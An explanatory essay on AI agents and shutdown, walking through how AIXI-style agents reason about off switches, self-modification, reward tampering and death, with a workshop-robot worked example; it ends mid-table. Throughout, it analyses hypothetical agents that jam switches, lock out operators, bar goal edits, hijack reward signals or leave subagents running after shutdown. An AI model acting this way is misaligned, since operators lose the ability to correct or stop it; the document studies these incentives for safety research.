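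Leike and colleagues tested a version of this problem in which a movable box blocks the way to a goal. The shorter route pushes the box where the agent cannot retrieve it, while a slightly longer one leaves it retrievable. The rewards the agent could see did not depend on what happened to the box, and both algorithms tested learnt to ignore whether they could move it back. The algorithms would have treated a box containing an off switch the same way.

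A more serious conflict arises if people control the reward. Suppose the switch is in a control room, next to a dial that sets the robot's reward at anything up to 1 per step. A robot that could take over the room in one step, turn the dial to its maximum and lock the door would expect 0.9 × 10 = 9, which again is more than 8. It would lock the door to keep people away from the dial, but this would also keep them away from the switch. AIXI would favour this plan even though it has no idea that the switch could end its computation.

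Sometimes an agent's task is itself to keep going. Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new chat window after the user has asked. It is rewarded for keeping the user talking, so it has a reason to do both even if it has no view about its own existence.

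An agent may also leave other programs running after its own processor has stopped. Carey and Everitt count a shutdown as complete only when any subagents the agent has created have stopped too. For example, the workshop robot might write a program to run the conveyor belt so that its arm is free for other work, and the belt would keep running after the robot was switched off.

One commenter on the 2012 post objected that AIXI's own preferences hardly matter, because any practical AI system will have electric fences and armed guards around it, and nobody can just turn off Google. The commenter also expected designers to make such systems act as though they wanted to stay on. The fences and guards are a weak objection if the operators control them, because the operators can still switch the system off. The point about design is stronger. If the designers deduct reward from the workshop robot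 whenever anyone opens its cabinet, the robot will try to keep out operators reaching for the switch as well as thieves, unless the deduction rule distinguishes between them.

These cases show that an agent without a self-preservation drive can still have other reasons to interfere with a switch. Self-preservation is an important reason, though, because it applies to almost any goal, and an agent that foresees shutdown has a reason to look for ways around each new safeguard. A blind robot interferes only where the switch happens to conflict with its work, and operators could prevent some of these conflicts by moving the cable or putting the switch and the dial in different rooms.

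### A switch that the agent does not look after

Blindness also removes any reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the robot notices a frayed wire in the switch and could mend it in one step. Mending it is worth 7.2 and ignoring it is worth 8, the same figures that stopped the robot from jamming the switch, so the robot ignores the wire.

Small accidents would then add up. If each job has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damaging the switch, the chance that it is broken after a thousand jobs is about 63%. The robot has no reason to report the damage, so the operators would have to keep testing the switch themselves. If frequent tests actually stopped the robot, it might learn to avoid them.

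Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or shut it down. They expect such a system to repair broken safety measures, or at least to tell its programmers about them. Thornley's narrower term, "shutdownable", requires only that an agent shuts down when people want it to. A blind agent might be shutdownable, but it isn't corrigible. Soares and colleagues found the same weakness in their indifferent agent. If it were writing software to control heavy machinery, it would give up nothing, however small, to make the machines obey a shutdown command.

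An easy shutdown also helps only if people realise in time that they need one. The modified design would fail, nigerweiss admits, if an AI became powerful enough to kill or manipulate everyone before they noticed a problem. In the post, nigerweiss guesses that getting from human level to far beyond it would take at least a day or two, but gives no argument for the figure.

The operators must also protect the robot from itself, because a blind robot might disable its own processor for a small gain in reward, as in the anvil example. Learning from such accidents can take many attempts. In another test by Leike and colleagues, a simulated robot that is not waterproof has to cross an island. Both algorithms learnt to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. In the simulation, breaking the robot only ends the episode early, but a workshop with one real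 robot would lose it the first time this happened.

The operators could try to teach the robot to protect its processor, for example by lowering its reward whenever something strikes the cabinet. But an anvil and an off switch both stop the processor, so a robot that learnt to expect no reward after losing its processor would avoid the anvil and also jam the switch whenever it thought a press was more than 11% likely. For the robot to avoid anvils but leave the switch alone, its designers would need it to treat the two events differently, either in what it predicts or in how it scores the result.

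## The claim that the same agent leaves its goals open to change

The 2012 post counts AIXI's indifference to shutdown as an advantage, but also describes a drawback with the same cause. According to nigerweiss, outsiders and the AI itself can alter AIXI's utility function "at any time, for any reason", which makes it "very unstable". The post gives no argument for this and doesn't explain what "can" means. Anyone with access to a machine's program can change it, however the machine makes its decisions, so the claim is informative about AIXI only if it means that AIXI would not resist such a change, or might make one itself without good reason.

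Both halves of the post's claim rest on AIXI's assumption that it will always choose the best action. The Alignment Forum's *Anvil Problem*, a reference entry on a site for AI safety research, mentions both destruction and change as events that this assumption leaves out. An agent that makes this assumption cannot foresee that it would act differently after being changed, so it has no reason to protect its goals.

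Suppose a technician plans to edit the workshop robot's program tonight so that it avoids work from tomorrow on. The robot could bar the door, which would take one step and leave a value of 7.2 from later work. It expects to work as normal with or without the edit, so it values leaving the door open at 8 and does so, just as it left the off switch alone. A robot that foresaw the edit's effect would value leaving the door open at only 0.8, and would bar it.

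### Agents that choose their own successors

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the claim into mathematical form. In its model, one part of every action affects the world, for example by moving an arm, and the other determines what the agent will be at the next step. In the policy-change version of the model, this second part specifies the agent's next policy. In the utility-change version, it specifies the next utility function, and the agent then acts optimally according to that function. An agent stays unchanged by specifying its present policy or function again. The model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any step and know which actions modify it.

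Learning does not count as a modification, because a policy covers every possible history and a robot that behaves differently after new percepts is still following the same policy. Physical damage can change the policy, and the examples Everitt and colleagues give include a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. By that standard, an agent that drops an anvil on its own processor also changes its policy, to one that does nothing. Self-destruction and goal change are then both policy changes, and an agent that overlooks changes to its policy will overlook both.

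The model has two ways to forecast the future. Under the realistic measure, each future action comes from whichever policy is in force by then. Under the ignorant measure, every future action comes from the present policy, whatever modifications the agent makes along the way. An agent must also choose which utility function to score the future with. These choices give three value functions:

$$\begin{aligned}
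\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q_t(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_t+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi}\,\bigr]\\
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_{k+1}+\gamma\,V^{\pi}\,\bigr]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q_t(ha_k)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,u_t+\gamma\,V_t^{\pi_{k+1}}\,\bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *t* is the step at which the agent makes its plan, and *k* is a step within the plan. *Q* is the value of taking action *a* at step *k*, 𝔼 averages over the next percept, and *V* is the value of everything that follows. The ignorant agent scores each step by its present utility function, *u* at time *t*, and assumes that its later actions will come from its present policy π. The hedonistic agent makes the same assumption but scores each step by the utility function it will have by then. The realistic agent scores each step by its present utility function but assumes that its later actions will come from the new policy.

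Everitt and colleagues expect agents with a dualistic view of the world to usually be ignorant. AIXI has such a view. They add that an agent could have a good model of self-modification and still plan with the ignorant value function. Ignorance in their sense lies in how the agent calculates value, so teaching it more about its hardware need not remove it.

### The robot and the panel

Suppose the workshop robot can open a panel on its own cabinet. Opening it earns a single reward of 0.9 instead of the usual 0.8, but sets off a fault that overwrites the robot's goal, and the robot never works again. For the hedonistic robot, suppose the new utility function scores everything 1. Leaving the panel shut is worth 8 to each of the three robots.

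| Robot | Later actions in its forecast | Scores the future by | Value of opening | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Normal work | Present goal | 0.9 + 7.2 = 8.1 | Opens it |
| Realistic | No work | Present goal | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | Leaves it shut |
| Hedonistic | Make no difference | New goal | 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 | Opens it |

(Strictly, the hedonistic formula scores even the step on which the panel opens by the new function, which gives 1 + 9 = 10. The choice is the same.)

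The ignorant and hedonistic robots both open the panel. The ignorant robot opens it only for the payment and loses its goal by accident, while the hedonistic robot opens it to get the new goal. If opening the panel paid 0.7, the ignorant robot would value opening it at 7.9 and leave it shut, but the hedonistic robot would still expect 9.7 from opening it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a test that distinguishes the two. It caps the value an agent expects after a change of goal at the value it would expect with the goal intact. If the cap changes the agent's best action, the agent's goal gives it an incentive to tamper. With a payment of 0.7, the cap lowers the hedonistic robot's forecast from 9.7 to 7.9, so the robot leaves the panel shut. The ignorant robot's forecast does not exceed the cap, so by this test it has no incentive to tamper, although it would still ruin itself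 for a payment of 0.9.

### What the theorems establish

Everitt and colleagues compare two policies for an ignorant agent that differ only in the successor they choose after one particular history. They prove that the two policies have exactly the same ignorant value. Both values are calculated as if the agent will keep following its original policy, and neither the percepts nor the scores depend on the modification, so the two calculations agree term by term. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore choose any successor, including one that ruins its performance.

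This supports a weaker version of the post's claim. An ignorant agent calculates no gain or loss from the change of goal itself, so it will not make the change if doing so takes even one step of work. It will change its goal when the change brings some other benefit, as it does with the panel, or when the change takes no work and the tie happens to be broken in favor of it.

The theorem about hedonistic agents has a shorter proof. If every step can score at most 1, no future can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the workshop robot. An agent that switches to a utility function with the constant value 1 expects this maximum, so no other policy can do better. The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and who won. A bug in the interface lets it submit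 a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. It then gives every position the maximum score, and its only remaining incentive is to prevent anyone from restoring the old function.

Everitt and colleagues consider this the worst possible failure, because the agent might then care only about surviving to enjoy its score, and could be hard to stop. They also allow for a milder outcome in which it doesn't care about being shut down, but leave open which conditions lead to which outcome. A constant utility function alone gives the agent no reason to prefer survival or shutdown, since it scores all futures equally. The danger comes from an agent that still plans hedonistically and treats the restoration of its old utility function as a loss.

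A realistic chess agent would not use the bug, because it would foresee that its changed self had no reason to win. The general theorem assumes that the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by the realistic value function. However the agent then modifies itself, the actions it takes will be as good, by its original utility function, as those of the original policy. The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor that would do worse after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so choosing that successor would lower the expected value. An optimal agent would not choose it, because it could do better by keeping its original policy. The successor it does choose must therefore act optimally too, and the same reasoning applies at the next step.

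Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but that is also true of ignorant agents, for which modifying themselves and not doing so have equal value. The new theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, but only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A realistic robot might adopt a program that would behave absurdly after an off-policy history, one containing an action the robot would never have chosen. If an operator forced that action, the robot could behave badly without contradicting the theorem.

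### The assumptions behind the theorems

The indifference and goal-preservation theorems both assume modification independence, which means that the utility function and the agent's belief about percepts depend on past modifications only through the world actions that accompanied them. AIXI's hypotheses need not satisfy this assumption. AIXI treats opening the panel as an ordinary motor command, and its hypothesis class includes environments in which all reward stops after that command. If the robot gives such environments a probability *p*, opening the panel is worth 8.1 − 7.2*p*, which is less than 8 once *p* exceeds 1/72, or about 1.4%. The indifference theorem therefore describes AIXI only when AIXI does not expect the modification to affect its percepts.

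Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, list three conditions for goal preservation and name common algorithms that fail them. First, the agent must evaluate future scenarios with a model and its current utility function, which model-free learners do not do. Second, it must predict how a modification will affect its later behaviour. Q-learning, a standard method that values each action as though the best ones will follow, fails this condition, much as AIXI does. Third, the reward function must not favour modification, as one learned from experience might. Ordinary learning programs therefore share AIXI's failure to protect its goals, so the failure does not depend on AIXI being incomputable. Most of these programs, however, have few opportunities to rewrite themselves.

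Some agents that meet the first two conditions would have a reason to change their goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that an advanced AI might do so to cooperate and bargain better. If the workshop robot's trading partners could inspect its program, it might gain by adopting the goal of always keeping its promises. This change would affect how others treat the robot, which modification independence rules out.

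Goal preservation can also be unwelcome, because designers might intend a utility function to change as the agent learns what they want. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with such a function would prefer to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns, because it judges the future by its present function. It might likewise remove a routine that makes it explore, if exploring reduces the value it gets in the meantime.

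### Changes that other people make

The 2016 results cover only changes the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues state this in a footnote and refer readers to work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring on agents that their environment can change. Everitt and colleagues prove nothing about changes made by the post's "third parties", although they do expect a realistic agent to resist designers who want to correct its utility function.

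The result about ignorant agents should also hold when an outsider changes the agent's policy. An ignorant agent forecasts as if it will always follow its present policy, so it makes no difference who replaces that policy. The guarantee for realistic agents does not carry over in the same way, because it depends on the agent choosing its own next policy and never choosing a worse one. A realistic robot would bar the door to the technician, but if the technician got in anyway, the robot's next policy could be anything.

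Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later built a model in which a user can change the reward function. Their example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between +1 and −1.

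An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A realistic agent that judges the future by its current reward function avoids the user and the switches, and collects rocks. An ignorant one neither avoids the user nor touches the switches, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds. The 2019 paper renames the realistic and ignorant agents according to whether they take account of their changing preferences. Everitt and colleagues derive the best actions for each type of agent from the model, without training any agents.

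The ignorant agent does best in this example only because the person on the square is the right one. It would walk over a vandal's square just as readily and then pursue whatever goal the vandal had chosen. The post is therefore right that third parties could change such an agent's goals without a struggle, at least if the change doesn't affect the reward the agent predicts.

Everitt and colleagues also split modification independence into three assumptions. The reward function must be private, meaning that it does not directly affect the rest of the world. It must give no information about how the world will develop. And it must score only states of the world, not future versions of itself. For the realistic agent, all three must hold to rule out every reason to interfere with its reward function except preserving it. For example, if the user's reaction to a changed reward function revealed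 something useful, a realistic agent might change the function to see the reaction. The ignorant agent doesn't need the second assumption, because its forecast leaves out anything it might learn from later reward functions.

### Changing the code and changing the reward

AIXI's utility function is the reward it receives, so "altering its utility function" could mean changing AIXI's own program or changing whatever produces the reward. AIXI would react very differently to these two changes.

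Suppose a technician flips a sign in the robot's program so that the robot will seek the lowest reward instead of the highest. The robot's forecast stays at 8, so it has no reason to prevent the edit. This case best fits the post's claim.

But the operators of a reward-driven robot would usually change its task in another way. Suppose a separate program watches the workbench and gives the robot a reward of 0.8 for every step it spends sorting bolts. To give the robot a new task, the operators would rewrite that program and leave AIXI's formula unchanged. To AIXI, the rewrite is an ordinary event in the environment that changes future percepts, and AIXI can learn to predict it. If the operators plan to halve the reward from the next step, doing nothing is worth 0.8 + 3.6 = 4.4, while keeping them out is worth 7.2. The robot would keep them out if it thought the cut was more than about 22%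 likely.

The robot would accept some new tasks. If the operators switched it from bolts to screws at the same reward, it would be indifferent, and if screws earned a higher reward, it would help them make the switch. The operators can therefore change its task easily as long as the change doesn't lower its reward, but they can't easily change its goals for any reason they choose. The robot would object if it had found a way to earn high rewards for something they don't want, which may be when they most need to change it.

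AIXI also has an incentive to change the reward program, as the robot did when it took over the control room and turned up the dial. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes this as hijacking the reward signal. An agent could instead change the information that reaches the reward program, for instance by holding a photograph of sorted bolts in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. The delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own percepts, is an extreme version of it.

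Under the 2016 classification, AIXI is ignorant about its own program but behaves much like a hedonistic agent towards the program that computes its reward. The boundary depends partly on how the designers describe the machine. Everitt and colleagues note that the standard mathematical description of a task does not mark any part of the environment as the reward function, so someone has to interpret a part of it that way.

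Suppose the designers can install the bolt-sorting program in either of two ways. It can send AIXI a number as part of its percept, or it can replace AIXI's utility function and score the history directly. A technician plans to overwrite the program with one that always returns 0, making the same edit to the same code on the same computer in either case. With the first arrangement, the robot predicts that it will lose all its reward, so it bars the door. With the second, it leaves the door open because it still plans as though the original program will choose its actions and score the results.

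In the second arrangement, the robot no longer gains by feeding itself a high number, but it still does not protect its goals, because it is still ignorant. Giving it a realistic value function would fix that, but would not by itself remove the problem with rewards. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not rule out an agent changing the percepts that its utility function takes as input. A realistic chess agent whose utility function is the reward received would refuse to replace that function with a constant. But it might still rewrite the chessboard program so that every position gives a reward of 1, since this would preserve its pursuit of reward and chess would matter to it only as a source of reward.

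### Agents that plan imperfectly

The guarantee for realistic agents also assumes that the agent never makes a suboptimal choice, which no machine could manage in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examine what happens if it makes small mistakes. They keep the 2016 model, in which the agent can name any successor, but allow its starting policy to fall short of the best expected value by up to ε. They prove that at step *t* the agent's expected loss, compared with keeping its original policy, can be as large as

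$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

and that some agents come within a factor of γ of this limit.

The growth comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step *t* counts as only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ when the agent evaluates its plan at the start. The starting policy can fall short by ε in total, so δ can be as large as ε divided by γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>. This limit rises exponentially until it reaches the most the agent could lose.

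Suppose the workshop robot accepts any plan within 0.1 of the best. It could then accept a plan to work for 42 steps and turn into a robot that never works again, because the lost work, valued from the start, is worth only 0.9<sup>42</sup> × 8, or about 0.096. After those 42 steps, the robot has lost its entire future value of 8. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to work for about 670 steps before stopping for such a plan to be acceptable. Tětek and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the limit is nearly exact. Each policy in a chain replaces itself with the next, and from some point on, all the policies choose the worse action.

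If a robot could not modify itself and its fixed policy stayed within 0.1 of the best after every history, its loss would be at most 0.1 at every step, so it would not decline like this. Self-modification removes this protection because the standard applies only to the starting policy, not to its successors.

Mistaken knowledge has a much milder effect. Tětek and colleagues also consider perfect maximisers whose utility function is off by up to ε at each step. These agents can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 for the workshop robot if ε is 0.01. This limit does not rise over time, and neither do the limits for errors in the agent's beliefs or discount factor. The agent still never picks a successor that it would consider worse. However, it preserves its slightly wrong goal as faithfully as it would a correct one.

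When ε is zero, the analysis reduces to the 2016 theorem, though the result holds with probability 1 rather than in every case. Any exceptions must involve percepts that the agent considers impossible, which the 2016 definitions rule out.

The exponential decline is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would undergo it. They assume that agents can modify themselves in any way at any time and that errors have a fixed maximum size, whereas real errors might be mostly tiny with an occasional large one. Their agents also cannot reason separately about their own unreliability. If they could, they might be more reluctant to change. Someone who really discounts the future would lose only ε, but the decline matters to people who care about the robot's work in the distant future and gave it a discount factor only to make planning easier.

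The model is also dualistic, since the agent changes itself through special actions and not through ordinary events in its environment. The model includes no operators who might notice the decline and correct it. Correction could also become harder over time. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that changes that improve an agent's short-term performance can damage its ability to learn from later feedback.

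## The reply that AIXI already has a notion of death

AIXI's hypotheses can leave some probability unassigned at a step. Martin and colleagues argue that this missing probability is AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die. If they are right, AIXI has had a notion of death since Hutter defined the agent, and the anvil objection is too broad. The claim that AIXI is easy to switch off would also be weaker, because an agent that expects a switch to end its rewards has a reason to jam it.

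### Death as the end of percepts

By death, Martin and colleagues mean that the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. For an environment ν, the measure loss after history *h* and action *a* is

$$L_{\nu}(ha)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha)$$

An agent dies at a step if the true environment produces no percept there. Its probability of dying is the true environment's measure loss, which is one minus the total probability of all possible next percepts.

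This definition suits the formalism because a policy gives an action only for a history that ends in a percept, so the interaction stops if the next percept never arrives. The definition is also flexible, since for any pattern of risk there is a semimeasure with matching gaps. A single hypothesis could assign the workshop robot a 1% risk per step when it sorts bolts and a 30% risk when it uses a crane.

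One conclusion of the anvil argument is that no hypothesis describes AIXI ceasing to choose actions. Measure loss qualifies this conclusion, since a hypothesis with measure loss describes a future in which AIXI makes no more choices. The choices end because the environment stops producing percepts, and AIXI's assumption that it will always choose well then no longer applies.

### Why the gap counts as a reward of 0

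Death could also be a permanent state in which the environment returns the same percept forever, whatever the agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that this state is equivalent to a missing percept for any agent that maximises reward, provided the reward in that state is 0.

The proof takes an environment μ with measure loss and builds a second environment μ′ from it. The new environment has one extra percept, the death-percept, which carries a reward of 0. Ordinary percepts keep the probabilities they had in μ, and the death-percept gets whatever probability μ left unassigned. Once it has appeared, it appears at every later step with certainty. The probabilities in μ′ therefore add up to 1, and until the agent dies a policy's value is

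$$V^{\pi}_{\mu'}(ha)=\sum_{e}\mu(e\mid ha)\bigl[\,r+\gamma V^{\pi}_{\mu'}(hae)\,\bigr]+L_{\mu}(ha)\,\bigl[\,0+\gamma\cdot 0\,\bigr]$$

The last term is the contribution of death. It is zero because death gives a reward of 0 now and a value of 0 later, so what remains is the value formula for μ. Every policy therefore has the same value in both environments, and a reward-maximiser behaves the same way in both.

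The mixture ξ is a semimeasure, so the result applies to AIXI's own forecasts. AIXI plans as though every gap led to a permanent reward of 0, although its formula doesn't mention death. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason about death effectively without representing it explicitly. Adding a special symbol for death, a repair discussed in Bensinger's dialogue, would therefore not change AIXI's choices if the symbol carried a reward of 0 and had the same probability as the gap.

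### How the reward scale sets the attitude to death

Martin and colleagues first study AIμ, an agent that knows its true environment, to separate its attitude to death from its beliefs about death. An action that is certain to be fatal leaves all the probability unassigned, so its value is 0. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids such an action whenever another available action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, any action AIμ might survive has a negative value, so AIμ chooses certain death whenever it can.

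These two theorems cover only certain death, but the value formula handles smaller risks in the same way. Suppose again that the workshop robot earns a reward of 1 for dropping an anvil on itself and goes back to normal work if it survives. Let *p* be the probability that the anvil kills it. Dropping the anvil is worth 8.2 × (1 − *p*), while working is worth 8, so the robot refrains once *p* exceeds 0.2/8.2, or about 2.4%. When the robot expected to collect the reward of 1 before a future of zeros, the threshold was slightly higher, at 1/36 or about 2.8%. It is lower here because death also removes the percept that would have carried that reward.

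If we now subtract 1 from every reward, each step of work gives −0.2, so working forever is worth −2. Surviving the anvil gives 0 at first and is worth −1.8 in total. Death is still worth 0, which is more than either. The robot will therefore drop the anvil whatever *p* is, and would most prefer one that is certain to kill it.

Subtracting a constant from all rewards normally doesn't change how policies rank. With probabilities that sum to 1, it would lower the value of every policy by 10 here. But death is represented by a missing percept, which has no reward to subtract from, so its value stays at 0 when it should have dropped to −10.

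Smaller shifts also make the robot more willing to risk its life:

| Subtracted from every reward | Value of working forever | Value of surviving the anvil | Robot refrains if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8.2 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 6.3% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.2 | 16.7% |
| 1 | −2 | −1.8 | It never refrains |

Martin and colleagues therefore describe the reward range as a kind of setting for the agent's self-preservation drive, and tentatively suggest using it to build an agent that would destroy itself before it became dangerous. A designer could also change the setting by accident, for example by replacing rewards for good work with penalties for bad work. An explicit death-state would prevent this if the designer shifted its reward along with all the others.

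### What AIXI learns from surviving

Unlike AIμ, AIXI has to estimate the risk of death from experience. If no action in its true environment can end the percepts, its estimate falls towards 0 over time, as it should. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate for the actions AIXI takes also falls towards 0 in a dangerous environment.

This happens because every dangerous environment has a safe counterpart, which rescales the probabilities of the percepts so that they add up to 1. Whenever AIXI survives a step, the safe version assigned the observed percept at least as high a probability as the dangerous one did. By Bayes' rule, the dangerous version can therefore lose weight relative to the safe one but never gain it. Only the agent's death could count in favour of the dangerous version, and AIXI cannot learn from that.

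Suppose the workshop robot starts with equal weight on two worlds that differ only in their risk. In one, every step carries a 10% risk of death, and in the other there is none. The chance of surviving twenty steps is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, in the risky world and 100% in the safe one. After twenty steps, a surviving robot therefore gives the risky world a weight of 0.12/1.12, or about 11%. Its estimate of the risk at the next step has dropped from 5% to 1.1%, but if it is in the risky world, the true risk is still 10%.

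A change of this size can affect what the robot does. Suppose an anvil hangs over the workbench on a rope that may be worn, and the robot can secure it by giving up one step of work. If the rope is worn, carrying on with work is worth about 3.8 and securing the anvil about 6.5. If the rope is sound, the values are 8 and 7.2. When the robot gives both possibilities equal weight, securing the anvil is better, at 6.8 against 5.9. After the robot has survived twenty steps, carrying on is worth 7.5 and securing the anvil 7.1, so if its first chance to secure the anvil comes then, it will leave the anvil hanging. AIμ would secure it at any point, because it knows the rope is worn.

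The robot's reasoning is sound given its starting beliefs. If 1,000 such robots are split evenly between the two worlds, about 61 of the 500 in the risky world will survive twenty steps, along with all 500 in the safe one, so a survivor has an 11% chance of being in the risky world. But the 61 survivors in the risky world all underestimate their danger, and they grow more confident that they are safe the longer they last. Martin and colleagues attribute this to an observation selection effect, since AIXI experiences only histories in which it is still alive.

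Their general theorem assumes that the true environment is computable. The proof adds up the expected squared differences between AIXI's forecasts and those of the safe version over all steps. The total is at most ln 2 times the complexity of the safe version, which is finite, so the differences must shrink towards 0. AIXI therefore ends up forecasting as if death were impossible on its present course. A robot with a steady 10% risk per step will almost certainly die long before then, so the theorem describes what it would come to believe if it kept surviving.

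However, AIXI need not conclude that it is immortal, because its estimate of the risk of death falls only for the actions it takes. Martin and colleagues give the example of an agent that can jump off a cliff or stay where it is. If the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, it never jumps. What it observes on the cliff top is equally likely whether jumping is fatal or harmless, so it learns nothing about jumping by staying there. It can become certain that it will live forever and still think that a jump would kill it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes more generally that AIXI is sure to learn the value of its actions only under the policy it follows.

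The anvil can work the same way as the cliff. If the robot starts with *p* at 5%, it will not try the anvil, and *p* may never fall. If it starts with *p* at 1%, it will drop the anvil, and if it survives, it will be more willing to drop it again. The starting value of *p* depends on AIXI's weights, which vary with the reference language, so the theorems don't guarantee that *p* will start high enough for AIXI to avoid the anvil.

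### Whether AIXI expects death in the right places

The anvil objection is about AIXI's hardware, which the definition of measure loss doesn't mention. Under that definition, AIXI can expect its percepts to end, but it need not expect them to end when something crushes its processor.

The program that simulates the workshop takes AIXI's actions as input at the arm cable. If an anvil crushes the simulated processor but spares the cables, the program keeps outputting percepts, so it has no measure loss at that point, even though the real robot would never receive another percept after such an accident.

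A program that stops producing output when the processor breaks would need an extra rule, and Bensinger argued that such additions make a hypothesis less likely. If the rule takes 10 bits and only these two programs have any weight, *p* is about 0.1%, which is below the 2.4% threshold, so the robot drops the anvil. The robot would refrain only if the rule fit into 5 bits.

Ordinary work does not raise *p*. A broader rule, under which every knock on the cabinet might be fatal, would lose weight each time the robot survived a knock. Introducing the robot to danger gently could therefore leave it less careful than before.

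Measure loss is not a reliable sign of danger, because it can also occur when the robot is undamaged. A program that prints percepts for exactly a million steps and then runs forever without printing another causes measure loss at that point, whatever the robot is doing. Measure loss is also not necessary for caution. AIXI can be cautious without it if it gives enough weight to programs that return a reward of 0 at every step after the anvil lands.

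Bensinger also told a commenter that a program that halts predicts the end of everything, AIXI included, and does not describe a world that continues without AIXI. The commenter replied that AIXI's hypotheses can model an entire universe, including states without the agent. The commenter seems right about what a program can compute, since it could stop printing and continue to simulate the workshop. But AIXI's formula counts only percepts, so it treats this program just like one that halts. An agent that maximises reward loses nothing by this, but an agent that cared whether another robot would finish its work would need to distinguish between the two programs.

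Measure loss also represents only the agent's complete end, but many accidents would leave the robot running with part of its memory or program changed. Bensinger argues that AIXI could learn to predict the readings of a sensor aimed at its own memory chips and still be certain that damage to its body would never corrupt its memories. A semimeasure can't fix this because it can't represent the next action coming from a damaged policy. Even a robot with an accurate *p* for fatal anvils would take no special care to avoid a blow that only scrambled its program.

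### Measure loss as ignorance

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter propose a different interpretation of measure loss from the one in the 2016 paper, which Hutter also co-wrote. They know of no strong argument that measure loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post announcing the 2025 paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death interpretation.

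Wyeth and Hutter's alternative treats the missing probability as a failure of prediction. When a program stops producing output, it is no longer useful as a model, but the world may well carry on. AIXI then knows nothing about how to divide the missing probability. They represent this ignorance with a credal set, the set of all probability distributions compatible with what the agent knows. For example, if an environment gives two possible percepts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, the missing 0.1 could belong to either or be split between them, so the credal set contains every distribution that gives the first percept between 0.7 and 0.8 and the second the rest.

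An agent with many distributions needs a rule for choosing between actions. Wyeth and Hutter examine a pessimistic rule, which values each policy at its lowest expected value under any distribution in the set. They compute this value with the Choquet integral, from the theory of imprecise probability, and prove that it equals the standard value when the lowest possible reward is 0. The worst case for the missing probability is then a reward of 0 at every later step, which is also how the standard formula values death.

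With its original rewards, the workshop robot therefore behaves the same way under both interpretations, so observing it would not reveal which is correct. Trying the anvil is worth 8.2 × (1 − *p*), and the robot refrains when *p* is above 2.4%. Under the death interpretation, it refrains because it might die. Under the other, *p* measures how far its hypotheses fail to predict what follows the anvil, and it refrains because it assumes the worst about the part it can't predict.

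The two differ when rewards are negative. If we again subtract 1 from every reward, rewards run from −1 to 0. The worst way to fill the gap is then a reward of −1 at every step, for a total of −10. Trying the anvil is worth −1.8 × (1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or −1.8 − 8.2*p*. This falls below −2, the value of working, when *p* passes 2.4%, the same threshold as before, so shifting the rewards doesn't make the pessimistic robot less cautious.

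Pessimism can also make an agent more reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount gives the first reward a weight of one half and halves the weight at each later step. Under the death interpretation, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers action 1.

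No reward in this environment is lower than 1, so a pessimistic agent fills the gap with a reward of 1 at every later step. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this raises the value of action 2 above 2/3. The exact value is 4/3, which makes action 2 the better choice. If the gap really is death, the pessimistic agent takes a 50% risk of dying at every step because it values death as if it would keep earning 1 per step.

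Ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. Another option is Solomonoff normalisation, which divides each percept's probability by the total:

$$\xi_{\text{norm}}(e\mid ha)=\frac{\xi(e\mid ha)}{\sum_{e'}\xi(e'\mid ha)}$$

Roughly, this ignores the hypotheses that have stopped making predictions and relies on the rest. Trying the anvil is then worth 8.2 to the workshop robot for any *p* below 1, so the robot drops the anvil even if *p* is 99%.

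| Treatment of the gap | Original rewards | After subtracting 1 from every reward |
|---|---|---|
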